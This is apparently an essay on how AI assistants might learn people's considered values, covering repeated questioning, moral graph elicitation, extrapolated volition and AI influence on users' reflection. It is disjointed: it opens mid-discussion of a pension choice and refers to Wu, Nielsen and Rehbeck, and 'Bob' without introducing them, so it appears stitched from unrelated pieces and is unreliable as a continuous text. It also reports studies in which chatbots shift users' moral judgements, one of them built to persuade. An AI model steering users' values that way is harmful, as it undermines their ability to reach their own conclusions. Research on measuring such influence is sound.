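Asking people the same question more than once shows how much their answers vary when nothing has changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses this method to study judgements about who should receive a transplant. Participants compared patients who differed in features such as dependants, time on the waiting list and past crimes, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Another comparison checked whether participants were paying attention. One patient would gain 15 years of life with no chance of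 rejecting the organ, while the other would gain nothing and was certain to reject it.

If both times the woman settles on the riskier fund in nearly every version, the assistant has good reason to buy it. If her answer still depends on how the assistant describes the funds, she probably has no settled preference. The assistant should tell her so and suggest a choice she can easily reverse.

Twelve questions at half a minute each take six minutes, and the conflicts take three more. A second round brings the total to about 18 minutes, which is reasonable for choosing a pension but far too long for choosing a carton of milk. Applying the procedure to all 160,000 comparisons in the dataset that Wu used would take 48,000 hours. A developer could instead test 1% of them in 480 hours and learn which kinds of comparison produce unstable answers.

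The main weakness is that a stable answer can come from a mistaken belief. The woman might choose the riskier fund in all eight versions because she believes share prices always recover within a year.

### Asking for reasons

If the assistant asks why she wants the riskier fund, it may discover the false belief. Reasons also help with situations that have never come up. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), the example is a scorpion in the bedroom. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want one there, although we have never seen the stranger near a scorpion, because we know that people want to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

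V(o) = r(o) + [sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects]

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person in itself, and Impact(o, x) is how much she expects it to help or harm her through its effect on x. Suppose a woman gets a flu jab that is worth nothing to her in itself. Catching flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the jab cuts her risk from 10% to 2%, so the jab is worth 8 to her. If she learns she is immune, the jab is worth nothing to her, but a system that had recorded only that she likes jabs would keep booking them.

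An AI system that knows why someone made a choice must still decide what to do if the choice rests on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should help someone smoke if he does so only because he falsely believes smoking is nearly harmless.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe moral graph elicitation, an attempt to collect reasons from many people and combine them. They tried it with 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a chatbot might receive: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one asking what weapons the rioters of January 6th had used.

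First, GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider when it answered. Some people began with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The interviewer then asked about meaningful choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It tried to keep only the considerations that mattered to them for their own sake. For example, when someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place that allows for intimacy reflects a value, while checking that it is open is a practical concern.

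The model then wrote a "values card", with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to, and the participant edited it until they were satisfied. About 97% of participants got a card.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's. Each participant read three and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a person as wiser if the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one. If most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation.

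The arrows make up the moral graph. To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages. Suppose three values each have an arrow to value A, and A has an arrow to value D. In a simple version of PageRank, every value starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its total. A then has 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55 points, and D has 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or about 4.02. D wins even though only one arrow points to it and three point to A, because the people who judged A wiser than other values indirectly support D. But the result also depends heavily on the people who judged the single step from A to D.

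The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop. About 89% of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants the position of their value in the graph, next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% thought the position was fair.

Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether the method gives weight to relevant experience. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose to the top of the PageRank results as the researchers included more participants, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The result is encouraging because nobody had to decide in advance who the experts were, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

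People can approve of a procedure that has steered them. GPT-4 wrote the stories, which presented each step as a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could check for this the way Nielsen and Rehbeck tested opposite rules, by writing an equally persuasive story about someone moving from the second value back to the first. If people often approved of both moves, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than anyone's values. The reasons people give can also be unreliable, since people in the choice-blindness experiments fluently explained choices they hadn't made.

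The process took a typical participant 15 minutes and used about 35,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so the trial doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot trained on it.

### Giving values a structure

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) treats the moral graph as one example of a "thick model of value", which specifies what counts as a value and how values support or improve on one another. A ranking of preferences lacks this structure, so it records an addiction in the same way as a friendship. Values stated in plain text can be too vague to guide action. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" doesn't determine whether an AI system should supply the answers, explain the ideas or refuse.

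Edelman and colleagues describe several tests that a system could apply before it accepts something as a value. It could require that the person cares about the thing for its own sake, that it has guided real decisions, that it holds up across many situations, or that it improves on a value the person held before. In their imagined example, a user tells an assistant that she wants "healthy living". The assistant asks what she cares about instead of trying to improve her blood tests, and learns that she wants energy and the joy of moving.

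Edelman and colleagues object that economists who try to remove errors from preferences need standards that the preferences themselves can't supply. Their own approach needs such standards too, such as when they exclude "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means to other things. They compare their rules to a grammar, which constrains sentences without dictating what anyone says, but rules that exclude acquiring wealth aren't entirely neutral. An advantage of the rules is that people can read them and object to them. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

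### Predicting where reflection would lead

A more ambitious system would work out what people would conclude on reflection without having them reflect. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but wouldn't get him the diamond.

Yudkowsky, an early researcher on how to make advanced AI safe, extends this idea to humanity. He proposes that a very powerful AI system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". He uses three measures of how far to trust such a prediction:

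- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Fred would accept the point about the box at once. He comes from a remote tribe, though, and might not recognise the Fred who, after years of study, had opinions about how to design an AI system.
- *Spread* is how much the predictions vary. Someone's future wishes may depend on chance events or on decisions she hasn't made yet.
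- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't.

The system acts only where many people's predicted wishes agree, and it gives more weight to strong, settled wishes, so a clear, strong wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. The system needs less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Where the predictions vary too much, it should leave people's options open or shut down safely rather than guess. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, reserves it for extremely advanced AI and for developers who are extremely confident they can give a system such a complicated goal.

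The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2012 to define an AI system's goal as whatever a particular person would write down after thinking for a very long time in a simulated environment, with a powerful computer to help. The system would only have to make good guesses about how the simulation would end, without running it. Christiano later distinguished this ambitious value learning from a narrow kind, in which a system learns someone's immediate aims, such as a tidy room, and leaves her in charge of the rest. *Alignment*, an online essay, suggests a much simpler version, in which a developer would instruct a very good language model to do what a chosen person would have wanted after careful thought, and rely on the model's knowledge of people to fill in the details.

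Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, set out another approach in 2019. It starts from the preferences a person already has, including her preferences about her own preferences. Suppose a smoker's craving has a weight of 5 and her wish to be healthy has a weight of 4. If she also wishes that cravings counted for half as much, the craving falls to 2.5 and her wish to be healthy outweighs it. This lets her own standards override her urges, without anyone having to imagine a superhuman version of her. But she may want to be both more disciplined and more spontaneous, and then the system needs a rule she hasn't supplied to resolve the conflict. Armstrong accepts that designers will have to make some of these decisions, and aims for an adequate result rather than a uniquely correct one.

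All these predictions are hard to check, because nobody can observe what Fred would have wanted after ten years of study. An assistant could test itself on shorter-term predictions. For example, it might record what it expects the newspaper subscriber to decide after a week's thought, hide the prediction from her so that it doesn't influence her, and then compare it with her decision. Accurate predictions would be some evidence that the assistant understands her, but they wouldn't show that its predictions about a much wiser version of her are right.

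There may not be a right answer. The computer engineer Wei Dai objects that giving someone different experiences produces a different person with different values. Anyone who idealises Fred therefore has to decide how much cleverer to make him, what he reads first and whom he talks to, and each decision could change the result. Dai thinks settling them would take a breakthrough in understanding how people ought to reason about philosophical questions. Savage's gambles show the problem on a small scale, since the result depended on where he started.

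Defenders of extrapolation reply that a system could act only where different ways of idealising people agree, and that many of the possible results would be far better than the world today. Critics doubt there would be much agreement, but that probably depends on the question. Almost any version of Fred would object if an AI system turned the solar system into paperclips, but different versions could easily disagree about what he should do with his life. This makes prediction better suited to ruling out disasters than to choosing between good lives.

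Yudkowsky advises a human helping a friend not to predict the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too keen to interfere. He thinks different precautions apply to a superhuman AI system. But an assistant that manages someone's subscriptions is much more like the human helper, and it would do well to follow the same rule.

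### Changing the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences can guide an assistant that someone keeps for years, because preferences change and may conflict or be incomplete at any one time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant. They argue that chatbot training already works this way to some extent. Annotators judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, and don't usually say which answer would be best for their own lives.

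On their account, a good assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants, and doesn't assume that she wants the same thing in every setting. If she is torn between two careers, the assistant helps her understand both and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It lets her values develop without manipulating them. It also takes other people into account, so it may refuse to help her harm someone.

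The people a system affects should agree on its standards. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories. If developers simply added up preferences, the users would win. Under a negotiated standard, the copyright holders might get a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people with different values will find it easier to agree on such rules than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Their approach also doesn't depend on any company being impartially benevolent.

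An obvious reply is that agreement depends on preferences too, since people accept a rule because of what they want and what they expect to happen without it. If a video service has taught its users to like autoplay, they will probably agree to a standard that allows it, and someone with few alternatives may accept terms she would otherwise refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that preferences are only evidence of what matters, and that a fair standard must be one nobody could reasonably reject. This requirement would exclude some bad bargains, but people would still have to decide which objections are reasonable.

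Where people haven't agreed on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards people *would* agree to. This again relies on predictions that nobody can check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that agreement matters less when a system hardly affects anyone but its user, since different people can then use different systems.

A standard for assistants also doesn't determine which milk the shopping assistant should buy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. Their approach adds guidance for when evidence of those preferences runs out. In hard cases, that guidance is often to inform the user and let her decide.

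### When the helper influences the answer

An AI system that helps people reflect also affects what they conclude, even if it only selects which considerations to raise. One proposed safeguard is for the system to support people's thinking but leave the conclusion to them. Developers have built such tools for personal decisions, investments, and annotation, where a language model questions annotators about their reasoning.

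Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested how neutral such help is. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models not to promote any values, recommend an action or settle the matter. A control group instead read a fixed list of considerations drawn from the same three models.

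Afterwards, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones than the control group did, mainly because they cared more about values such as achievement and power. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person in these groups scored higher than about 64–69% of the control group. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. But people's advice on the earlier dilemma contained words and ideas from their conversations, and in real life they might already have acted on that advice.

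An assistant that asks a woman what she wants at the end of a long conversation may record a temporary shift as her considered view. It should ask again later, without the conversation in front of her. Waiting helps less when the system sets out to persuade. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and co-authors in which five-minute chats with a chatbot built to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks.

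Some other safeguards look weak. Consulting several models may not cancel out their influences, because all three models in the experiment moved people in nearly the same direction. Users' opinions of a model are also a poor warning of its influence, because they didn't predict who had shifted. In an earlier study that Rahman and colleagues describe, warnings didn't protect people from a deliberately biased writing assistant. The assistant also influenced people more when it was interactive than when they saw the same suggestions as fixed text, which is a reason to give people a written list of considerations when the stakes are high.

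Rahman and colleagues could detect the shift because they assigned people to groups at random. Developers could likewise randomly assign some users to reflect alone and others to reflect with an assistant, then compare the groups some weeks later. This would show the assistant's average influence, but not which users it had affected or whether the influence was good or bad.

To judge that, researchers need a way to distinguish learning from distortion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, counts a change of mind as genuine moral learning if the user thinks about the AI system's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents her values. Its criteria also allow a system to help her put into words a value she already held. They sensibly don't treat every change as harm, but they rely on how she feels afterwards. Bob,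 whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist, might feel that his new views were entirely his own. Edelman and colleagues list how to distinguish moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

Another safeguard is to let people inspect and correct what a system has learned, as they can with a values card. This should catch clear errors but may miss subtle ones. When the page showed Wu's annotators an answer they had rejected and presented it as their own choice, most accepted it. Users might be less likely to accept an inaccurate card if it quotes their own words than if a model wrote it.

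### Leaving people free not to reflect

People may also prefer not to reflect. Reconsidering 20 small decisions a day for 18 minutes each would take six hours. Some pleasures depend on spontaneity, and a man who orders cake on impulse hasn't necessarily made a mistake. If the preferences he would have on reflection have no special authority, it is unclear why an assistant should overrule what he wants now. Yudkowsky thinks that when a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow people's values to change through exploration, or even to drift.

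However, leaving people alone doesn't protect their freedom if somebody else is steering them. The shopper who never thinks about milk buys what the shop puts at eye level. Other people have already reflected and want help sticking to their decision, like the gambler who asks a casino to turn her away. Some mistakes may also be too serious to leave to impulse. Yudkowsky argues that a genie would not be helping Fred if it granted him a fatal wish just because he had told it to stop arguing.

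An assistant could decide how much to consult a person based on how much is at stake and how easily she can undo the choice. It could buy the usual milk without asking, mention once that nobody has opened the newspaper since January, and insist on a second conversation before it moves a pension. She should be able to turn most of these questions off. She may do that without much thought, but she can turn them back on.
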